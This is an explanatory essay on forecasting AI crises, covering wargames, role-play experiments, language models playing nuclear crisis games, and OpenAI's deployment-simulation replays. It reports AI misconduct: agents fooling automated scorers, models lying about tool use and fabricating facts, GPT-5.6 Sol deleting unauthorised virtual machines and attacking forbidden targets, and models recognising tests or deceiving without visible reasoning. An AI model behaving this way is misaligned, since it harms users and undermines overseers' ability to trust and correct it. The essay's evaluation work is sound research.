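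The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, runs a longer game that can take more than six hours. *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* lists roles such as the US president, China and the head of an AI company. One participant plays the AI and draws its goals at random from a set that includes harmful goals, benign ones and mixtures of the two. Whether the AI turns against people can therefore vary from game to game, whereas RAND's script settles this in advance. But a human player still has to imagine how the AI would pursue its goals, and the organisers set the odds of drawing a harmful one, so how often harmful goals come up is not evidence of how often a real AI would have them.

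A participant in two versions of this game reported opposite results. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international pause in development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the organisers gave these qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed this to China having less computing power and influence, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not want to stop. This explanation is plausible, but two games are too few to show that the change of government decided the outcome. The AI's goals may also have differed between the games, and another person involved thought China's player could have pushed harder for an early deal.

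In the second game, the companies' safety tests failed to catch the AI's harmful goals because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The same participant thought that real developers also lacked good tests for subtler attempts to gain power. Anyone can investigate this without trusting the rest of the story, including who won. The participant was much less sure that real systems would be as persuasive as the AI in the game, even though persuasion had helped it win.

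Another player wanted an accurate simulation and complained that the outcome of a clever strategy depended on what the game master had time to decide on the spot. This player had also tried a different, 90-minute AI game and thought they had learned about as much from it.

### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies now hold crisis exercises, mostly in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. A swarm of agents might escape from an internal test, or someone might misuse a publicly available model. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams discuss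 a range of scenarios but said the company does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

These planners also start from the disaster and focus on what follows. According to Curi, they assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would face obstacles, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the many models that anyone can already download. Much of the work is trying to educate members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. This planning may help the companies, but it would do little for a hospital that had lost power. Outsiders cannot check who takes part in the exercises or whether anything changes afterwards.

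Many industry insiders also told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. That is closer to a forecast than anything in RAND's exercises, although Curi reports no probabilities and no agreed definition of a major event.

### Arguments for and against

The best argument for these exercises is that they can expose gaps worth fixing even if the scenario never happens, as in the earlier example of the bank's night shift. The gaps players report still need checking, because a think-tank analyst playing a cabinet member may not know which plans exist, especially secret ones.

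These exercises also take little time. The four runs of Robot Insurgency took about 100 hours of players' time, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a full-scale war game can take a year or more to plan. A short format lets organisers reach busy officials and repeat the session with different people. Rich Girven, one of RAND's organisers, sees the games as practice and argues that people have to practise preparedness before they need it. Girven also argues that the games bring feedback to an area of policy that is still mostly speculative.

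Another benefit is shared understanding. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that players came to see how rivals' actions could defeat good intentions, and found it easier to discuss possibilities that had seemed too speculative for work. They describe these effects as their own impressions and say that a separate study, using surveys and interviews, is under way. No comparable group spent an afternoon reading about the same subject instead, so we can't tell how much the game itself contributed. Even a large change in players' beliefs would not be a benefit if the game made them confident of something false.

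The players are few and unrepresentative. All five Intelligence Rising games held at conferences were at effective altruism events, and members of that movement tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the players' actions more realistic, but they want other teams to run games with people from other parts of the world.

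The choice of players can determine the recommendations. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario in which China starts a crash programme to build AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American development or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

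RAND answers that it wants variety more than a representative sample, because people with different experience will notice different problems. That is a good answer if the aim is to discover problems, since one player's observation can be valuable even if nobody else makes it. But it does not justify using the number of groups that agreed to estimate how real committees would behave. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down suspect machines. Even if they had been a random sample of such committees, Wilson's formula would give a 95% interval of 51% to 100% for the share of committees that would want to do the same.

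Running more games helps only partly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games, and its report on economic effects also draws on 26, but one scenario appears in both, so some games may be counted twice. All the games also come from the same organisation and use the same basic format.

That format also affects the findings. *Robot Insurgency*'s notetakers were listening for missing capabilities and playbooks, and the report lists seven capabilities and five playbooks. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a similar result from six sessions of another RAND scenario, in which players never established whether China, an AI out of its operators' control or someone else had launched a series of cyberattacks. Those players also wanted clearer playbooks. The agreement may reflect a real lack of plans, but a notetaker who looks for missing plans in every session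 will usually find some. The findings would be more informative if notetakers also recorded how often players thought an existing plan was good enough.

Smith and colleagues present their list as a record of what came up and describe the report as an initial view. They also propose changes that would answer part of the criticism. In later runs, RAND could let players trace the attack quickly, or give the country better-protected infrastructure, and see whether players respond differently. If RAND assigned groups to these versions at random, it would have the control group that these exercises have lacked, and could find out whether tracing the attack quickly changes what players recommend.

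## Do role-play and war games predict what people decide?

RAND's players wanted to shut down suspect machines, but nobody can check whether a real National Security Council would do the same, because the crisis in the exercise has never happened. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, avoided this problem by testing role-play on disputes that had already ended. Green disguised each dispute, asked people either to predict the decision or to act out the dispute, and compared the results with the real decisions.

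### Eight real disputes

In one of the disputes, in 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Green changed the names and offered three possible outcomes: Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Ten groups of students acted out the talks, and in nine of them Syria released water, as it did in reality. About half of the students who only read the description and picked the outcome they thought most likely were right.

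In the role-plays described in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), each player first read a description of one role and then an account of the dispute. The players formed groups with one person in each role, introduced themselves in character, and held formal meetings or private talks until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then marked the option on Green's list that matched their decision. If they had run out of time, they marked the one they thought the group would have chosen.

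Students and game theorists also forecast the same disputes without role-playing. The students used their own judgement. The game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, had volunteered after Green emailed several hundred of them. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight disputes. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

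| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
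| Employee contests a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages give each dispute equal weight and cover 354 forecasts by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 from role-plays. Role-play did best in every dispute. The most common role-play outcome matched the actual decision in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the most common answer among game theorists. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only four of the 14 role-plays ended that way, although nine more reached a similar result.

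Few people would have expected these results. Before presenting the research to business schools, police educators and other audiences, Green asked 77 people how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. In fact, the game theorists did no better than students who used their own judgement, and those with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less.

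### Acting a role or thinking about it

People who want to predict a rival's decision often try to imagine themselves in the rival's position. *Role Thinking*, a later study by Green and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, tested this method on nine disputes. Postgraduate students at a naval college were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices acted out the same disputes, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. So role-play's advantage seems to come from the bargaining between players, since thinking carefully about the other side's view was barely more accurate than guessing.

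Exercises about rogue agents differ in whether players take opposing roles. In Robot Insurgency, all the players sit on the same American committee, and nobody plays China or a company that has to switch off its own data centre. The players discuss how such parties might react, which is close to the method that failed in *Role Thinking*. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise and Intelligence Rising had opposing roles, so they are more like Green's role-plays.

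Structured analogies require fewer resources than role-play. Experts list past situations that resemble the one they want to forecast, rate how similar each is, and record how it ended. An administrator then derives a forecast from their answers. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) report that 46% of these forecasts were right, compared with 32% when experts used no formal method. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of the forecasts were right, about as good as role-play.

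That last condition would be hard to meet when forecasting what a rogue agent would do. Before 2026 nobody had dealt with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, though many people had dealt with computer worms or stolen data. The choice of analogies can also determine the forecast. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) discussed Green and Armstrong's use of the method on public alarm about global warming. He found the general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed".

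*Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) tested several methods of forecasting the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics. An earlier version of the paper reported a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved on unaided judgement by only 8.4% on average. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing one another's, improved accuracy by 22.3%, and groups that discussed the forecast together improved it by 40.6%. Those groups did not play the parties to a dispute, so their success doesn't replicate Green's result.

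### Objections to the experiments

Role-play's advantage over game theorists is probably real for disputes like these, even though there were only eight. If the two methods were equally accurate, role-play would come out ahead in all eight by luck about once in 256 tries. Role-play's accuracy on a new dispute is much less certain. It was correct in seven of the eight, which gives a 95% interval of 53% to 98% by Wilson's formula, assuming the eight were a random sample. Green chose disputes that had enough information available, and says that nobody can show they are representative.

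The short lists of outcomes are a more serious problem. For six of the eight disputes, the lists were written after the real decision. A writer who knows the outcome may make it look more natural than the alternatives, or include details in the description that lead players towards it. But the lists for the football and nurses' disputes were written beforehand, and on these two role-play averaged 71%, while students and game theorists both averaged a little under 40%. This is reassuring, although two disputes are too few to settle the matter. A list also can't help predict an outcome that nobody thought to include.

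Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. In three disputes, including the one over the Euphrates, most of them thought no option completely matched the real decision. Role-play still scored better, averaging 6.6 compared with 4.3 for game theorists and 4.1 for options picked at random.

Green and Armstrong also had an interest in the result. Armstrong had been promoting role-play as a forecasting method, and about a third of the 105 role-plays came from his earlier studies. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong describes telling Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the first paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' concerns. Armstrong argues that the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, could take as long as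 they liked, and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students in a class who might not have taken the exercise seriously.

Green's first paper included a sixth dispute, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its products. Game theorists were right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong recalculated the results without this case because nobody had played the consumers, so there was no bargaining between opposing sides. Green later left it out too. The reason is sensible, but Armstrong gave it after the results were known. Adding the case back to the other eight gives averages of 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists, so role-play was still more accurate on average.

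The comparison is a weaker test of game theory itself, since there is no evidence that the game theorists built formal models. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, invited supporters of game theory to repeat the research, and Armstrong asked them to suggest disputes that would suit their methods. Nobody had sent Armstrong any by 2002, and in 2005 Green knew of no comparable study by anyone else. The 62% is best treated as a promising result from two closely connected researchers until independent researchers run such a test on unresolved disputes.

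### Exercises compared with later events

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how they would behave in the new wholesale market, so its executives played the three companies' managers in simulated trades. The executives ignored the results because the simulated behaviour was so unlike what they expected in the real market. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

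Contact's exercise seems to have predicted well but prepared nobody, the opposite of the British war game of 1905. A record of the players' decisions kept during an exercise can show whether it predicted anything, but the exercise's value as preparation depends on what people changed afterwards.

Armstrong reports a case in which role-play did less well. The International Institute of Forecasters was negotiating royalties for its journal with the publisher John Wiley. Most role-plays ended in agreement, but the real negotiations ended with the contract cancelled, so role-play failed by a simple count of right and wrong. However, 42% of the role-plays ended in cancellation, while people using their own judgement put the chance at 12%. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.34 for role-play and 0.77 for judgement. Both are worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but the role-plays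 would have given the Institute a much stronger warning than its own judgement.

People tend to remember the exercises that came true, which makes exercises look more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 companies each rehearse a crisis that has four possible endings, and their exercises are no better than guessing. About 25 exercises will match what happens, and those 25 companies will have a success to report. Contact's manager may have been right about the electricity market, but the account comes from an interview after the event, and we can't tell from it how many other firms ran simulations that misled them.

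Royalty negotiations are a more useful example because Armstrong recorded the share of role-plays that ended each way, including the outcome most of them got wrong. Organisers of AI exercises could do the same by listing the decisions in advance, running several groups, and keeping every group's result. Most published accounts of such exercises describe what players thought and recommended, so a later reader can choose which of these to compare with what happened.

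### Decisions after an agent's release

Green's disputes had a few identifiable parties with known interests, and they had to choose from a short list of outcomes. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, adds that the method works best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes, and that players should somewhat resemble the people they represent. Some decisions that would follow an agent's release meet these conditions quite well.

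Role-play is probably best suited to forecasting whether a company will disclose an incident. The roles might be the developer's executives and lawyers, the company whose systems the agent entered, and a regulator. They could announce the incident at once, tell only the victim, wait for an investigation, or say nothing. Companies do choose differently. Hugging Face disclosed quickly, while Google stayed silent about Gemini for a long time. Ten different groups could act out the case, and the share that chose silence would be the forecast probability of silence. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one dispute take about 50 hours of expert time, most of it spent writing the description.

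Role-play is less well suited to forecasting whether a government would shut down networks. The main parties are known and their options are fairly few, but what they want depends on who they think is responsible, as it did for RAND's players. Organisers could run separate role-plays for each explanation and weight the results by how likely officials would be to believe it, though someone would have to estimate that likelihood separately. In an invented example, if 80% of groups ordered a shutdown when they blamed an AI agent and 30% did when they blamed China, and officials were equally likely to believe either, the forecast would be 55%.

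Role-play is a poor way to predict whether anyone will notice the problem. When OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run in June, they were dealing with one alarm during ordinary work. A player who receives the same alarm in an exercise about rogue agents already knows that it matters, and would probably stop the run. The organisers could hide the subject of the exercise and mix the alarm in with routine tasks, but that would be an unannounced drill, not the kind of role-play Green tested.

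The open-source maintainer who refused the malicious change in AISI's test is an intermediate case. The maintainer could only accept the change, refuse it or ask for revisions. But the agent had invented several of the people applying pressure, and a role-play would be informative only if the person playing the maintainer did not know this either.

The agent is the hardest role to play. A person playing a "rogue AI" would probably seek power, money or survival, because those motives are familiar, and would be unlikely to think of fooling an automated scorer, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. The other players would then respond to the wrong opponent. A small group also cannot stand in for thousands of strangers deciding independently whether to install a piece of software, because those decisions involve no negotiation to act out.

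### Language models as players

If people are expensive and hard to gather, organisers may want language models to take the place of human players. Models can play hundreds of games in hours, and an organiser can specify each player's background. The US military tried replacing human players with computer models long before language models existed. This produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons, according to work cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024).

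In an influential 2024 test, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act as countries in simulated crises. The researchers scored each model's tendency to escalate over time, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Several models escalated, which raised concern about governments taking advice from them. But a test with only models cannot show whether people in the same crisis would have been calmer.

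Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, for a war game about a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended a response and rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had malfunctioned and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan what to do next. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams in the same game, and compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 possible actions.

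GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the humans on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These counts may overstate the agreement, because with only 48 human teams a real difference could easily go undetected. The newer models also matched people on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate a human player better.

Two other findings raise more doubt about replacing human players with a model. The simulated team discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony", with little real interaction between the players. And describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results. Green's role-plays seem to work because people with opposing interests bargain with one another, and that bargaining is missing when a model writes a polite conversation between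 six versions of the same character.

Later models have not solved the problem. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as university students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, each model made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the same as the 17% to 33% expected from random guessing among three to six options. Agreement was highest for a wildfire, where most parties wanted the same thing, and lowest for a dispute over the Arctic.

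Matching students' decisions is also a weaker test than predicting what governments do. Neither of these studies compared the models' decisions with what officials later did, whereas Green compared role-plays with real outcomes. Researchers could run models through Green's eight disputes, but the results have been public for two decades and a model may have learned them in training. Unresolved disputes would be a fairer test.

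In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as opposing leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The models bluffed, kept track of each other's reputations, and never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing.

War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%, though at least one side could still have used them in 95% of games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly escalated an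 already extreme choice, and Gemini chose it deliberately once.

The results depended heavily on how the game was set up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. No people played the same games, so we can't tell from the results how much more willing the models were than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning.

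A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes a smaller test that supports the same conclusion. Its authors had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the authors gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the authors then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear use. The authors suggest that the objectives in a game, more than any warlike tendency in the models, may explain the escalation that earlier researchers found.

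This is a plausible explanation, but the authors ran each of the three versions only a few times. If that meant three runs, and all three ended in nuclear use after the change, the 95% interval for the rate would still be 44% to 100%. The test also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and the authors say they do not know which difference mattered. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not correct a bias that the same model has in every game.

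Other researchers make modest claims for the method. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore theories of conflict and states that the models cannot replace experiments with people or the study of history. In emergency planning, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) found that simulations were more useful for helping officials reason together than for forecasting. Both uses are reasonable, and neither requires the model to choose as a real official would.

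In an exercise about a rogue agent, a language model might be more useful playing the agent, which is the role people play worst. Human officials could then at least respond to an actual model's moves rather than to one person's guess about how an AI would behave. The organisers would have to be careful with the model's instructions, because telling it to spread and seize factories would largely determine whether it tries, just as Red's new objective changed the border crisis. A fairer version would give it an ordinary task, such as earning money, and let the players find out whether a crisis occurs.

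## Can replaying past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

OpenAI has many examples of ordinary tasks in people's conversations with its earlier models. Deployment simulation replays some of these conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave.

### How the replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps. First, researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model and cut off each conversation after the chosen message. Second, the unreleased model writes the next response. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe, then a shopping list, then the cost of the ingredients. GPT-5.4 might receive everything up to the question about cost, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and answer only that question.

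Third, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. Fourth, a grading model checks each response against a fixed list, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. Fifth, after the release, they grade a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

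The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader always fails to detect a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the observed rate will both be near zero, and the forecast will look accurate. For deception, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model that deceived people without writing down its intentions could go undetected both times.

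The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents, use through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. The main test therefore covered chat, although the models could use some tools, such as web search.

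### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rates of harmful content. These were changes by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, in categories that OpenAI also tests in another way. For example, the replayed rate of hate content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The exception was sexual content from GPT-5.2, which became more common when replay had predicted it would become rarer.

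OpenAI's other test uses difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases. Three of its six misses were about extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed any of the difficult conversations, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult conversations in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

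Replay got 12 of 13 predictions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 99% by Wilson's formula, assuming the cases are independent. The researchers fixed only four of the 13 predictions before seeing the outcome, all for GPT-5.4, and replay got all four right. They made the other nine in hindsight.

### How close the predicted rates were

To measure the size of an error, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

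$$\text{multiplicative error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}},\ \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2, because each is off by a factor of 2. A ratio suits rare events better than subtraction does. Subtraction gives the same error for a forecast of 1 per 100,000 when the rate is 10 as for a forecast of 301 when the rate is 310, though only the first is a serious mistake.

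OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across the GPT-5-series forecasts. The method still has to beat the obvious baseline, persistence, which here means assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The table compares replay with persistence in six of the 20 categories, three in which replay did better and three in which it did worse. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

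| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of replay | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
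| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Across all 20 categories, replay had no overall advantage. The researchers had committed in advance to a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards probabilities close to what happens. Replay scored better than persistence in 11 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two times in three. Based on the published rates, the median error was about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error was 21 for replay and about 5 for persistence.

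The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If fabricated facts were left out, replay would have done better than persistence, but it would have been much further behind if lying about tools were left out instead. So the test does not show that persistence is the better method either.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is weaker evidence for replay than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for persistence.

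Replay had a smaller error than persistence in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer cannot simply use replay for the first group and persistence for the second, because nobody knows before a release which categories will change. But persistence can never predict a change, and a developer deciding whether to release a model may accept some false alarms in return for a warning.

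The forecasts were a slightly less strict test than "preregistered" suggests. The researchers filed a first set before the release, then improved the replay system and filed a second set on 20 April 2026, more than a month after the release. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found two mistakes, one of which was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made persistence look worse than it was. They corrected it and published the results at each stage. None of the three versions shows a statistically significant advantage over persistence.

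### The calculator-hacking forecast

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do sums but behaves as if it had used the tool to search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period. The automated audit found it when they later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the release. However, one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of what else the audit might miss.

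OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show this behaviour 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. The observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI had predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

Two things could have gone wrong. Users might have talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had with GPT-5.2, or the replay might have treated the model differently from the real service. To separate these explanations, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The conversations then matched, so any remaining difference from the observed rate had to come from the replay environment or from chance. The two sources multiply:

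$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{replay of own conversations}}{\text{observed}} \times \frac{\text{replay of older conversations}}{\text{replay of own conversations}}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of changed conversations. The two effects can offset each other, as when the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error.

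The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replay and the software that served real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It is also a warning about simulation in general, because a mismatch in the surrounding software seems to have produced an error of 21 even though the researchers had the real conversations and the real model.

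Later results suggest that the environment has improved. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. These figures measure how faithful the replay is, not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had called the replay system "still experimental", and OpenAI changed it so much after making its forecasts for GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly check them. It promised to make such checks a priority. Most of the evidence on forecast accuracy therefore comes from GPT-5.4.

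### Behaviour too rare to appear

Replay can only find what happens in the sample. If a model does something once in a million responses, the chance that it never happens in 100,000 replayed responses is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

So the researchers would see nothing nine times out of ten. With a sample of 1.3 million responses, they would still miss the behaviour 27% of the time, and they would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After release, a service would produce about a thousand cases in a billion responses.

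Researchers may not recognise a behaviour from a single example. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Given their assumptions, searching about 700,000 real conversations let them rule out new kinds that occur more than about three times in 100,000. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Researchers could measure rarer behaviours by replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the unequal sampling, but only if they can tell which conversations are risky.

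Rare but harmful behavior may be the most serious statistical problem in predicting what an agent will do on the open internet. An agent that breaks into one company in a million sessions could do more damage than one that often exaggerates how much work it has done.

### Replaying coding agents

Researchers can replay a chatbot conversation by giving the model some text. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and one task can involve hundreds of such actions. Letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm that the researchers want to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools, generating the reply when the agent tries to open a file or contact a server.

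Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A judge, also a language model, saw a real run and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids: the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell the runs apart.

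A simulation can fool a judge and still get the rate of misbehaviour wrong, so OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding tasks. The simulated rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. Comparing rates is a more useful check, although wide error bars make it easier to pass. Simulations fooled the judge less often in later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, where it picked OpenAI's simulated run as the real one about 42% and 43% of the time. The judge in those tests was a newer model, which may be better at spotting a simulation.

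Later observation gave some support to one forecast about coding agents. Replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI did not publish the predicted and observed increases as numbers that outsiders could compare. The forecast was also easier because some of the replayed tasks came from employees using an early version of Sol.

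In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol and Astra replayed the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also built a test that placed a tempting but forbidden target near an extremely hard hacking task. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the improvement was much smaller in more realistic settings. A forecaster relying only on the purpose-built test might have expected the problem to disappear, while the replays suggested that it would roughly halve.

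### Whether models recognise the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Replay should reduce this problem, because the conversations come from real people who were not testing models for OpenAI.

Williams and colleagues gave fresh copies of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of the model's behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Their reasoning suggested that they relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they misclassified as tests were from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

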